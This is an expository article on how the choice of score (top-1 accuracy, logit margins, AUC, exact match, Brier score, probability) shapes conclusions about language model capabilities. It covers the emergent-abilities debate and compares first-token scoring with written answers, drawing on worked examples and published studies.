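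A false conclusion can sound odd on its own, so a model could do well on the logic task without checking the premises. The maze task was designed to avoid this weakness. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic task, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. On foils that keep the same words but swap who does what, the probe's AUC was 0.592 without premises and 0.915 with them, so it does detect some real checking of premises. They report this control for the probe but not for the margin, so it is unclear how much of the margin's 0.887 comes from logic and how much from noticing odd sentences. The maze result for a 1.7B model is cleaner evidence of an offset hiding an ability, because the model couldn't rely on how a position sounded. Its accuracy was 52.5%, but its margin had an AUC of 0.799, and a new cut-off raised accuracy to 70.9%.

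*Masked by Consensus* (2026) warns that a probe may succeed using only features of the question that any model could pick up, such as its topic. The hidden state also contains information specific to the model, such as whether it recalled a fact.

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) comes closer to a clear case of concealment than any of the three logic and maze tests. On the Llama models it tested, uncertainty computed from log-probabilities predicted failures with an AUC of only 0.411–0.417, slightly worse than guessing, although probes could detect errors. But general uncertainty doesn't measure the margin between two named answers. A model's uncertainty can be the same on questions it gets right and questions it gets wrong, while it still gives the right answer a higher probability than a named wrong one.

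Another failure fits none of the three regimes. When the prompt replaced the word labels with arbitrary letters, "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that doesn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one order of the options, meaning that invalid items outranked valid ones in 97% of pairs. The model evidently separated the two kinds of conclusion but attached the letters the wrong way round. Moving the cut-off can't correct this. If the margins were −1 on valid items and +1 on invalid ones, it could raise accuracy from 0% to 50% at best, whereas reversing the sign would raise it to 100%. An AUC far below 0.5 is as informative as one far above it, so a researcher who treats every low AUC as a missing ability would misread this case.

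### Is it always a preference for yes?

Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several models whether sentences were grammatical and reported a bias towards answering yes. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near the ceiling on everything except centre embedding (clauses nested inside clauses), where people also scored slightly below chance.

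This comparison removes both the yes/no cut-off and the need to understand the question, so it can't show which of the two caused the failures. Another of their results suggests that the cut-off was not the only problem. When they used the exact prompt that people had seen, the bias towards yes disappeared in three of four models, but one of those three, davinci3, still performed near chance.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tests this more directly. His 282 sentence pairs depend on stress. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", it is natural to stress "senator" in "Phil gave a book to the senator", and odd to stress "book". He asked models about each sentence separately and scored a pair as correct if

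$$\log P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{good}) + \log P(\text{No}\mid\text{bad}) > \log P(\text{Yes}\mid\text{bad}) + \log P(\text{No}\mid\text{good})$$

If we move the terms for the good sentence to one side and those for the bad sentence to the other, this becomes a comparison of two margins, $m_{\text{good}} > m_{\text{bad}}$, and any constant preference for yes cancels. The yes/no scores were the weakest of the methods Pasternak tried, while the probabilities of the sentences themselves favoured the good one more often than chance in all 17 models. A constant preference for yes can't explain that gap, but Pasternak acknowledges that his yes/no prompts may have been poor.

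Sentence probabilities were not always the best measure either. When he showed Gemma 4 31B both sentences and asked which was better, it chose correctly on up to 95.3% of pairs, well above its score from sentence probabilities. He suggests that models rarely mark stress unprompted, with capitals or bold type for example, so the probabilities of sentences that do are a noisy measure. Replacing top-1 accuracy with a continuous score therefore doesn't guarantee that an ability will be detected.

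### What rank and top-k add

Rank and top-k accuracy (the share of prompts on which the right token is among the k highest-ranked tokens) are coarser than the continuous scores but, unlike top-1 accuracy, they show near misses. In the elephant example, tiny-stories-1M ranked " road" third. This is much better evidence that the model had the right kind of continuation than a rank of 20,000 would be, but top-1 accuracy counts both as failures.

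Rank and top-2 accuracy add nothing in the yes/no case. If no other token ranks between YES and NO, NO ranks second on every invalid item, and top-2 accuracy is 100%. A model that favors YES over NO by a margin of 3 on every item, valid or not, would get the same ranks.

Even where rank helps, it ignores the size of the gaps, as pairwise accuracy does, and it responds unevenly to change. Thousands of unlikely tokens can have nearly equal logits, so a tiny increase may lift one of them by thousands of places. Yet if the top token's logit is 12, a second-place token whose logit rises from 10 to 11.9 stays second. This unevenness makes the mean rank unstable. If nine prompts have rank 1 and one has rank 10,001, the mean is 1,001 and the median is 1. Tokens unrelated to the task can also change the rank, just as a drop in the logit of " the" alone made " Mary" the top token in the four-token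 example.

Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the choice of score matters by plotting several scores across the layers of GPT-2 medium in a single patching experiment, using the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank jumps around layer 15, when the answer reaches second and then first place, but doesn't reflect the other changes. The probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly, and levels off after layer 18. The log-probability levels off after layer 17. Someone looking for the important step would therefore look around layer 15 if they plotted only the rank, but around layer 17 if they plotted only the probability.

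The jump in probability comes from the softmax. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but a probability of 15% to about 57%. Heimersheim and Nanda likewise say that the same contribution can add 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting level. Over part of its range, probability therefore behaves almost as if it had a hard cut-off, although it has none.

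### Does a model that never gives the right answer lack the capability?

A natural objection is that a model that never emits the right answer can't do the task, whatever its margins. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar response in the grammar dispute, which holds that humans judge grammaticality absolutely, one sentence at a time, and not by comparing two sentences. Someone who checks arguments for a living also sees them one at a time, and part of the job is knowing where to draw the line between good and bad ones. A checker who approves everything is useless, even if they approve of the good arguments slightly more.

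The objection is correct if the claim is that the model outputs the right answer. With the original prompt and greedy decoding, Qwen3-0.6B does not verify arguments. The fitted cut-off doesn't change this, because it is part of the researcher's procedure, not the model.

The objection is weaker if the claim is that the model would sometimes give the right answer when sampled. A finding that the model "never" answers correctly applies only to greedy decoding or to a limited number of samples. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that if 128 samples contain no correct answer, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%. With a margin of 2.93, the 0.6B model would answer NO about 5% of the time if it could choose only between the two words. An occasional correct NO is still poor evidence, because the model would sometimes answer NO to valid conclusions too. To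 count as evidence, NO must be more frequent on invalid conclusions than on valid ones, as in the invented example, where the rates are 12% and 2%.

The objection fails if the claim is that the output distinguishes valid conclusions from invalid ones, because an AUC of 0.887 shows that the logits carry information about validity even though the model answers YES every time. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use "auxiliary oversight" to mean the mistake of assuming that a failed task always shows a missing competence. They count a factor as auxiliary if it lowers performance but is conceptually separate from the competence being tested. The two sides can agree on every measurement and still disagree about the capability, because the readiness to answer YES is auxiliary if the question is whether the model tracks validity, but not if the question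 is whether it can judge a single argument.

Published definitions disagree in the same way. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if measured performance stays significantly above a baseline across similar questions and prompts. Otherwise, the capability is "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out and "absent" if the model needs further training. The 0.6B model's verification ability would be latent, because four worked examples bring it out. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) instead defines having a capability by what a layer of the network carries, which would suggest that the model already has the ability.

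Open questions are harder to settle than yes/no ones because a model may never propose the right answer. Gekhman and colleagues also tried asking the model to check proposed answers, using the probability of the token "True" as the score. On the question about the Volvo B58 bus, Gemma 2 9B gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for "Volvo Buses", an answer it had not produced once in 1,000 samples. This high score isn't good evidence of a hidden ability, because the wrong answer "BMW Group" also received 0.980, and "BMW" received 0.941, ahead of the correct "Volvo" at 0.926. The model gave "True" a high probability for all four answers and ranked wrong answers level with or above right ones, so no cut-off can separate them.

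## What does the dispute over emergent abilities show about thresholded scores?

A thresholded score can hide that a single model, such as Qwen3-0.6B, ranks valid conclusions above invalid ones. It can also make steady improvement across increasingly large models look like a sudden jump. Much of the dispute over emergent abilities is about how often that happens.

### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Performance stays near chance up to a certain model size and then rises well above chance, so nobody could predict the rise by extrapolating from the smaller models. They measured size by training compute and by parameters, the numbers that a model learns. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3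 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

Wei and colleagues also considered whether the score caused the jumps. Exact match, which accepts an answer only if the whole string is right, could hide gradual progress. They measured the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests. The loss fell as models grew, even among small models whose other scores stayed near chance. But they thought the lack of partial credit was at best an incomplete explanation. Jumps also occurred on classification tasks, and jumps on three text-generation tasks persisted under every score BIG-Bench provides, including some that give partial credit.

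### Why exact match rises late

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the score could explain much more than that. Suppose an answer has $L$ tokens and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of getting the first two right is $p \times p$, and each further token multiplies it by $p$ again, so

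$$\text{exact match} = p^L$$

For a five-token answer, the exact-match score is 3% when $p$ is 0.5, 33% when $p$ is 0.8 and 77% when $p$ is 0.95. Over the same values, the expected number of wrong tokens, $L(1-p)$, falls from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25. The slope of $p^L$ is $Lp^{L-1}$, so raising $p$ by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to exact match when $p$ is 0.5 and about 4 points when $p$ is 0.95.

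Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as the number of parameters $N$ grows, following the power law $(N/c)^\alpha$, where $c$ is a positive constant and $\alpha$ is negative. Since $p = e^{-\text{loss}}$, exact match becomes $\exp(-L(N/c)^\alpha)$. In the invented example below, the loss halves with every tenfold increase in size.

| Parameters | Loss per token | $p$ | Exact match, 5 tokens | Expected wrong tokens |
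|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.03% | 3.99 |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | 1.8% | 2.75 |
| 10 billion | 0.4 | 0.67 | 13.5% | 1.65 |
| 100 billion | 0.2 | 0.82 | 36.8% | 0.91 |
| 1 trillion | 0.1 | 0.90 | 60.7% | 0.48 |

The loss column changes gradually, but exact match is almost flat at first and then climbs steeply. A small test set makes the flat part look even flatter. On 100 questions, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero, and the 1-billion-parameter model would score zero about one time in six.

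Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is false, and the resulting error can be large. If a model gets all five tokens right on half the questions and all five wrong on the other half, $p$ is 0.5 and the formula predicts an exact match of about 3%, but the actual score is 50%. They defend the formula on the grounds that its curves resemble the published ones.

Multiple-choice accuracy doesn't involve this multiplication, but it has a cut-off. On a question with two options, the model gets no credit as the correct option's share of the probability rises from 10% to 49%, then full credit once that share passes 50%.

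### Tests of the reply

In the most direct test, Schaeffer and colleagues gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must change to turn an output into the right answer, the improvement was smooth. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ predicts.

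Since the outputs were identical, the difference between the two curves must come from the score. This is strong evidence about these two tasks, but with only four models and a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, the experiment can't rule out a real jump in between.

For other models, they had to rely mostly on published results. Of 39 BIG-Bench scores, at most five showed any sign of emergence, and two (multiple-choice accuracy and exact match) accounted for over 92% of the abilities that Wei had labelled emergent by hand. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of BIG-Bench results use those two scores. If most do, most jumps would appear under them even if the scores did not cause the jumps.

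"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, since LaMDA's outputs were available. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities for the options and the ideal ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. The jumps disappeared under this score, which has no cut-off.

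On some text-generation tasks, the jump remained even with partial credit. However, two of the partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues used, BLEU and ROUGE, can themselves change abruptly, which weakens the argument from partial credit. BLEU compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and takes a geometric mean, so the whole score is zero if the score for any run length is zero. A perfect three-word answer can therefore score 0 because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum, a variant of ROUGE, fell steeply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%.

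Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced jumps in image models. In a family of small networks, reconstruction error fell smoothly as network size increased, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. This shows that a score can create an apparent emergent ability, but not how many of the published ones arose that way.

The caption to the preprint's main diagram opens and closes with the claim that the researcher's choice of metrics creates emergent abilities. The conference version keeps the opening claim but softens the closing one to say that the choice of metric can explain the observed abilities without any fundamental change in the models. The paper also states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

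*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* leaves open which score people should care about. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it is often the nonlinear score, because a model's usefulness depends on that score. For example, a sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong. The same paper also suggests hindsight bias, since researchers may identify the smooth score only after seeing the jump.

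### Flat stretches under a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a tipping point in performance that remained when they used continuous scores. They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested snapshots on 12 datasets. They plotted performance against pre-training loss, the average loss on the training text, instead of model size. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about equally well.

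On eight datasets, performance improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed gradually. Those four were MMLU (exam questions in English), C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exam collections with the probability of the correct choice and with the Brier score. Both showed the same tipping point. The Brier score did improve before that point, which might seem to support the mirage argument, but it can improve without any gain in knowledge. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one random option scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores

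$$(1 - 0.25)^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$$

Neither model's probabilities contain any information about which answers are correct. Before the tipping point, the Brier scores were no better than 0.75, the score for assigning equal probabilities to four options, so the improvement could come entirely from less confident guessing. The same objection applies to LaMDA's smooth Brier curves wherever they are no better than the score for equal probabilities.

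This result is good evidence that a cut-off isn't the only cause of a flat stretch. It is weaker evidence that the ability appears suddenly, because performance climbed gradually after the tipping point. Du and colleagues tried continuous scores only on the exam questions. They scored the word problems by exact match, so the $p^L$ argument could still explain the flat stretch on those problems.

Du and colleagues suggest that the flat stretch on the exam questions in MMLU and C-Eval occurs because these tests are harder and need a broader range of knowledge. Another possible cause is that the models had not yet learned to answer in multiple-choice format, but scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start.

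### Two clusters of training runs

Most graphs of performance against model size show one training run per size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random seeds, which fix the random choices in training. In one experiment, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

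Clusters like these can produce a jump in one series of models and a smooth curve in another. The graph jumps if a seed gives a failing run at one size and a successful run at the next, but not if both runs come from the same cluster. The average over all seeds can still rise steadily. If 20%, 40% and 60% of runs succeed at three successive sizes, the average improves by equal steps, even though most runs fail at the second size and most succeed at the third.

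Exact match could have caused the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues tried a continuous error score. They took the loss on each sequence's worst token and averaged it over sequences. This is a sensible counterpart to exact match, because a single wrong token also decides exact match. The continuous score has no cut-off, but the runs still formed clusters.

They then tested whether the same thing happens in a pre-trained language model. They reset the final attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B to random values and trained the model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 seeds per mixture.

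| Share of MMLU in the training data | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 seeds |
|---|---|
| 5% | near 0% for most |
| 10% | one cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| over 20% | about 25% or more for all |

Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so a model with accuracy near zero isn't choosing among the options. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower cluster to a failure to follow the answer format. With 10% MMLU data, the loss also formed two clusters, and a statistical test rejected a single peak (p < 0.001). The clusters are therefore real, but in this experiment they differ mostly in the ability to give a valid answer. The addition experiment is better evidence of clusters in a skill itself, though it used tiny models and an artificial task.

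These results only partly support either side of the dispute. The runs still formed separate clusters under a continuous score, so the difference between failing and successful runs isn't an artefact of thresholding. But the model size at which scores jump in one series may be due to chance in its random seeds, and smaller models may also be able to learn the skill, only less often.

Other recent work is also mixed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not others. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. These jumps suggest that the models really do reorganise, but the measures describe the text in general rather than success at a task. *Agentic Large Language Models*, from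 October 2026, still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### From log-probability to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that replacing accuracy with a continuous score does not make performance on multiple-choice tests predictable from model size, so cut-offs are not the whole problem. They used five model families and twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a score followed training compute across the models in a family, and they repeated this for each step in the calculation of accuracy.

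The calculation starts with the log-probability of the right choice. On the ARC Challenge benchmark, this log-probability had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Exponentiating it gives the probability, which preserves the order of the models and so leaves rank correlations unchanged.

Next, the probability of the right choice is divided by the total for all the listed choices, which gives its share:

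$$s = \frac{p_c}{M}, \qquad M = \sum_{i} p_i$$

where the sum runs over the listed choices. Now only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Turning the shares into a Brier score made little further difference. Turning them into accuracy, by giving 1 if the right choice has the largest share and 0 otherwise, lowered the correlations again. The same order of scores, from most to least predictable, held in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks and model families.

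The drop at the step that computes the share comes from the probabilities of the wrong choices. A hypothetical four-option question shows how increases in those probabilities can cancel out an increase in the probability of the right choice.

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, probability | 1% | 4% | 30% |
| Right choice, log-probability | −4.6 | −3.2 | −1.2 |
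| Strongest wrong choice | 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| Other two wrong choices together | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Right choice, share | 50% | 40% | 75% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The log-probability of the right choice rises with every increase in model size. Accuracy goes from 1 to 0 and back to 1, because the medium model gives one wrong choice a higher probability than the right one. Nobody could predict this change from a score of the right choice alone, even a continuous one.

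Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the difficulty. A wrong choice lowers accuracy only when its probability exceeds the right one's, so the average probability of wrong choices is a poor guide to how many questions the model gets wrong. The 2024 paper suggests predicting the probability of every wrong choice on each question separately. It doesn't settle whether this is feasible, since the probability of the wrong choices can vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the right one.

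### What applies to a check on one model

A capability check tests one model on one set of prompts, so it can't show whether an ability appears suddenly or smoothly as models get larger. Even if a jump in arithmetic was a mirage of the metric, it doesn't follow that the small models could do arithmetic. In the example with five-token answers, the 1-billion-parameter model improves on the 100-million-parameter one in every column but still gets over 98% of the answers wrong.

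Predictability isn't a reason to prefer log-probability for a capability check. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found it the easiest score to predict from compute, but compute doesn't vary when there is only one model. Log-probability is predictable partly because it doesn't depend on how much probability each wrong choice receives, and a researcher needs that information to judge whether a model can tell the right answer from the wrong ones.

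The random-seed results limit how far a pass or a failure by GPT-2 small generalises. Another model of the same size, trained on the same text from a different seed, might fall into the other cluster.

The $p^L$ formula applies to a single model whenever the answer has several tokens. A model with 3% exact match on five-token answers may be getting half the tokens right, so the score per token is also worth reporting. For one-token answers, such as the names in the indirect object task, $L$ is 1 and the formula changes nothing. The warning about small test sets also applies to a single model.

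*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists precautions against mistaking an artefact of the score for an emergent ability, and several would also suit a capability check. It recommends using a continuous score, varying the prompts, separating easy items from hard ones and removing worked examples. Removing the examples responds to an argument by Lu and colleagues, reviewed in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), that supposedly emergent abilities come from a combination of learning from examples in the prompt, memory and knowledge of language. A model that passes only with examples may owe its success to them, as Qwen3-0.6B largely did on the logic task.

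Continuous scores bring a risk of their own, which is that a rising log-probability may reflect the answer's format and not the task. Suppose a model learns only that a letter from A to D should follow the word "Answer", and the probability of each letter rises from 1% to 24%. The log-probability of the right letter goes from −4.6 to −1.4, a large improvement, but the model still can't tell the right letter from the wrong ones. Splitting the score into two parts exposes this:

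$$\log p_c = \log M + \log s$$

In this example, $M$, the total for the listed choices, accounts for the whole gain, while the share $s$ stays at 25%. In the table of three models, the log-probability rises by 1.39 from the small model to the medium one. The total contributes +1.61 and the share −0.22, so the medium model is more likely to give one of the listed answers but slightly worse at choosing the right one. When the choices are words instead of letters, $M$ may also rise because the model assigns more probability to words that fit the topic.

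In the 2024 study, the probabilities of right and wrong choices typically both rose as compute increased, as they would if models were learning the format. But format can't be the only reason for such a pattern, because Wei and colleagues saw right and wrong choices improve together even after normalising the probabilities over the listed choices, which removes any change in $M$. They attribute this to larger models giving less extreme probabilities.

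Suppose a model is given two options and assigns 99.9% to one of them at random. Its mean log-probability is about −3.5 for the right option and the same for the wrong one. For a model that gives each option 50%, both values are about −0.7. The second model's log-probability for the right option is much higher, although both models are guessing. The mean logit difference between right and wrong is zero for both models, so it correctly shows no progress. On the three tasks that Wei and colleagues examined in this way, the log-probabilities of right and wrong choices eventually separated, and accuracy rose substantially at the same scale.

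## How can a large logit difference go with a low probability?

A logit difference determines how two answers divide their probability between them, but not how much probability they have to divide. Write $d = z_c - z_w$ for the difference and $M = p_c + p_w$ for the pair's total probability. The right answer's share of that total is $1/(1+e^{-d})$, as with the two names in GPT-2 small, and so

$$p_c = \frac{M}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad M = \frac{e^{z_c}+e^{z_w}}{e^{z_c}+e^{z_w}+R}$$

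where $R$ is the sum of $e^{z_v}$ over every token outside the pair. $R$ appears in $M$ but not in $d$. If the other tokens' logits rise, $R$ grows and $p_c$ shrinks towards zero, while $d$ stays the same. The difference sets only a ceiling. When it is 4, the right answer's probability can't exceed 98.2%, but it can be as close to zero as you like.

In the four-token example, the logits were 12 for " the", 10 for " Mary" and 6 for " John". The table shows what happens if the logits of both names rise or fall together by 5.

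| Change to both names | " Mary" | " John" | " the" | Two names together | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.09% | 0.002% | 95.2% | 0.09% | 4 |
| none | 11.4% | 0.2% | 84.2% | 11.6% | 4 |
| +5 | 93.4% | 1.7% | 4.7% | 95.1% | 4 |

In all three rows the logit difference is 4, so " Mary" is about 55 times as likely as " John". The rows differ in how likely a name is to come next. In the first row, sampling would produce " Mary" about once in 1,150 draws, so the model would almost never output either name. GPT-2 small is a much milder case. It ranks the right name above the other on 99.3% of prompts and gives it a mean probability of 49%.

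### Where the rest of the probability goes

A low total can have several causes, and only some of them count against the model.

- The other tokens may be correct answers in different words. In the example, " her" has 4.2% and could well refer to Mary.
- They may begin a sensible continuation that isn't an answer, as " the" does in "John gave the keys to the porter".
- They may be formatting. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, asked Mistral-7B-Instruct and falcon-7b-instruct for a number, and both most often began with a bare space, because the prompt templates had left it out. When the researchers supplied the space, a digit came next.
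- The model may really not know. If it has never learned a country's capital, it may spread its probability over a hundred cities.

The last case can also produce a large logit difference. The right city may have a much higher logit than a particular wrong city just because its name is more common in the training text. Printing the ten highest tokens, as `test_prompt` does, quickly shows which of these cases applies.

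A model can answer correctly even after a first token it was unlikely to choose. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) forced models to begin their replies with each of their 20 most probable first tokens and measured how often the finished replies were correct. Gemma4-31B-it gave nearly all the probability to its top token, but its replies were correct about equally often after the other tokens. The choice of first token mattered more in a base model, where correctness fell from 70.0% after the most probable token to 55.3% after the twentieth. These tokens opened longer replies, so the result applies to different ways of starting a reply, not to one-token answers such as " Mary".

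### Several wordings for one answer

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described how different wordings of a correct answer compete for probability. One of their examples asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water and offers "whirlpool bath" and "puddle" among the choices. A language model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is also correct but isn't listed. That leaves less for "whirlpool bath", which may then get a lower probability than "puddle". In another example, GPT-3 chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chose "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

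Using a logit difference doesn't avoid this problem. The difference doesn't depend on the logit of "bathtub", but it is still lower because "whirlpool bath" is a rare wording and so gets a lower score.

The proposed correction, domain conditional pointwise mutual information, divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 0.1% after the question and 0.001% after the generic phrase, while "puddle" has 0.4% and 0.02%. The question makes the first answer 100 times more likely and the second only 20 times, so the corrected score picks "whirlpool bath". In logarithms, the correction subtracts one difference from another:

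$$\left[\log p_c - \log p_w\right]_{\text{question}} - \left[\log p_c - \log p_w\right]_{\text{generic phrase}}$$

With these invented numbers, the subtraction gives −1.39 − (−3.00) = +1.61. The same subtraction would also show when a city is ahead only because its name is common.

On the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC Easy, another science test. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) points out that such losses may occur because an answer that fits many different questions has a high generic probability, which the correction penalises.

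They also worked out when competition between wordings can't matter. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" 35%, leaving 10% for everything else. Even if that 10% consisted entirely of synonyms for "puddle", the total for the puddle concept would be 45%, and the choice would stand. In general, unlisted wordings can't change the choice if

$$1 - M < p_{\text{first}} - p_{\text{second}}$$

where $M$ is now the total for all the listed answers and the right-hand side is the gap between the two most probable ones. If the two answers had 46% and 44%, the total would still be 90%, but the unlisted wordings could reverse the choice.

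When many wordings are acceptable, another option is to grade the whole answer instead of scoring tokens. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) has the model answer freely and uses a second model to compare the reply with a reference answer. The second model's grades agreed with human grades about as well as human graders agree with each other. This method handles different wordings well, but it doesn't produce a logit that a circuit researcher could trace.

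### Does the first-token score match what the model writes?

When the answer is one token and decoding is greedy, the model writes its top token first. If a score compares only the listed answers, the highest-scoring one may not be what the model writes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this mismatch in six chat models. For each multiple-choice question, they took the option letter with the highest first-token probability, then let the model write a full reply and used a trained classifier to identify the option it chose. These are four of their results on MMLU, where the prompt told the model to give only a single letter.

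| Model | Two readings disagree | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Comparing accuracies alone would hide most of the disagreement. For the smallest model, the readings differ on half the questions but accuracy differs by only six points, because many disagreements are between two wrong answers or cancel out. Some disagreements arose because a model opened with a word such as "Sure" or refused to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in one MMLU subject, moral scenarios, so the first-token score for that subject counted answers the model never gave.

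*Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also held up better when the prompt changed, except in a Mistral model whose two readings already matched. But the gap isn't inevitable. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning about fables, treats the two methods as equivalent at a temperature of 0. Its answer labels were consistently among GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens, but the methods are equivalent only if the most likely token is one of the labels, which a researcher can check directly.

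In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) started the model's reply with words such as "my answer is:" and then scored the option letters. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 33.9% to 72.1%, while Qwen-2-7B's hardly changed (68.9% to 69.1%). Gemma's 33.9% came from comparing only the four letters with one another, so the scores were misleading even as a comparison between letters, and low total probability on the letters can't be the whole explanation. One reason such comparisons can mislead is that the token "A" can also begin a sentence such as "A possible answer could be C", where it is wrong to count it as a choice of option A.

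Guo and colleagues produced a more extreme case with newer models. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers, given only a short note, would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. But the quoted question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and the models followed that instruction first. Qwen3-4B's top token was an answer letter on 118 of 120 prompts, and the five permitted numbers had a median total probability of about $1.4 \times 10^{-15}$. A program that rescales the five probabilities to add up to 1 would still return a normal-looking forecast.

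Across three Qwen3 models, that forecast predicted whether a reader was right no better than chance (AUC 0.493). Starting the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the AUC to 0.615, but the forecasts were still poor. Their squared error was slightly higher than that of always answering 50%. Restoring the total let the researchers measure the ability they were asking about, which was weak.

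### The case for each score

A researcher studying how GPT-2 small chooses between Mary and John has good reason to ignore whether a name comes next. In the table of shifted names, a component that adds 5 to every name's logit raises the probability of " Mary" from 0.09% to 11.4%, and adding another 5 raises it to 93.4%. This component would look central to the task if judged by probability, although it does nothing to pick the right name. Its effect on the logit difference is zero. Heimersheim and Nanda count this as an advantage of the logit difference, as does the TransformerLens notebook.

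Probability also levels off near 1, so a component that doubled a logit difference from 5 to 10 would add less than one percentage point. The highest probability a single answer can reasonably get depends on how many good answers there are. If 20 answers are equally acceptable, a perfect model might give each 5%.

On the other side, the logit difference can't show that both answers are far from the top of the vocabulary. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, studied how models build up an answer letter from layer to layer, and plotted both logits and normalised probabilities. They give three reasons for the probabilities:

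- Probabilities give an idea of where the answer ranks in the whole vocabulary, which is what matters for greedy decoding.
- Probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits are on different scales.
- Probabilities distinguish a change in the answer tokens from a change in all tokens.

The second and third reasons apply most strongly to single logits, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the difference between two of them, and a given difference corresponds to the same probability ratio in any model. But a difference of 4 may be ordinary in one model and enormous in another, so the difference alone doesn't show how strong the preference is relative to that model's typical differences.

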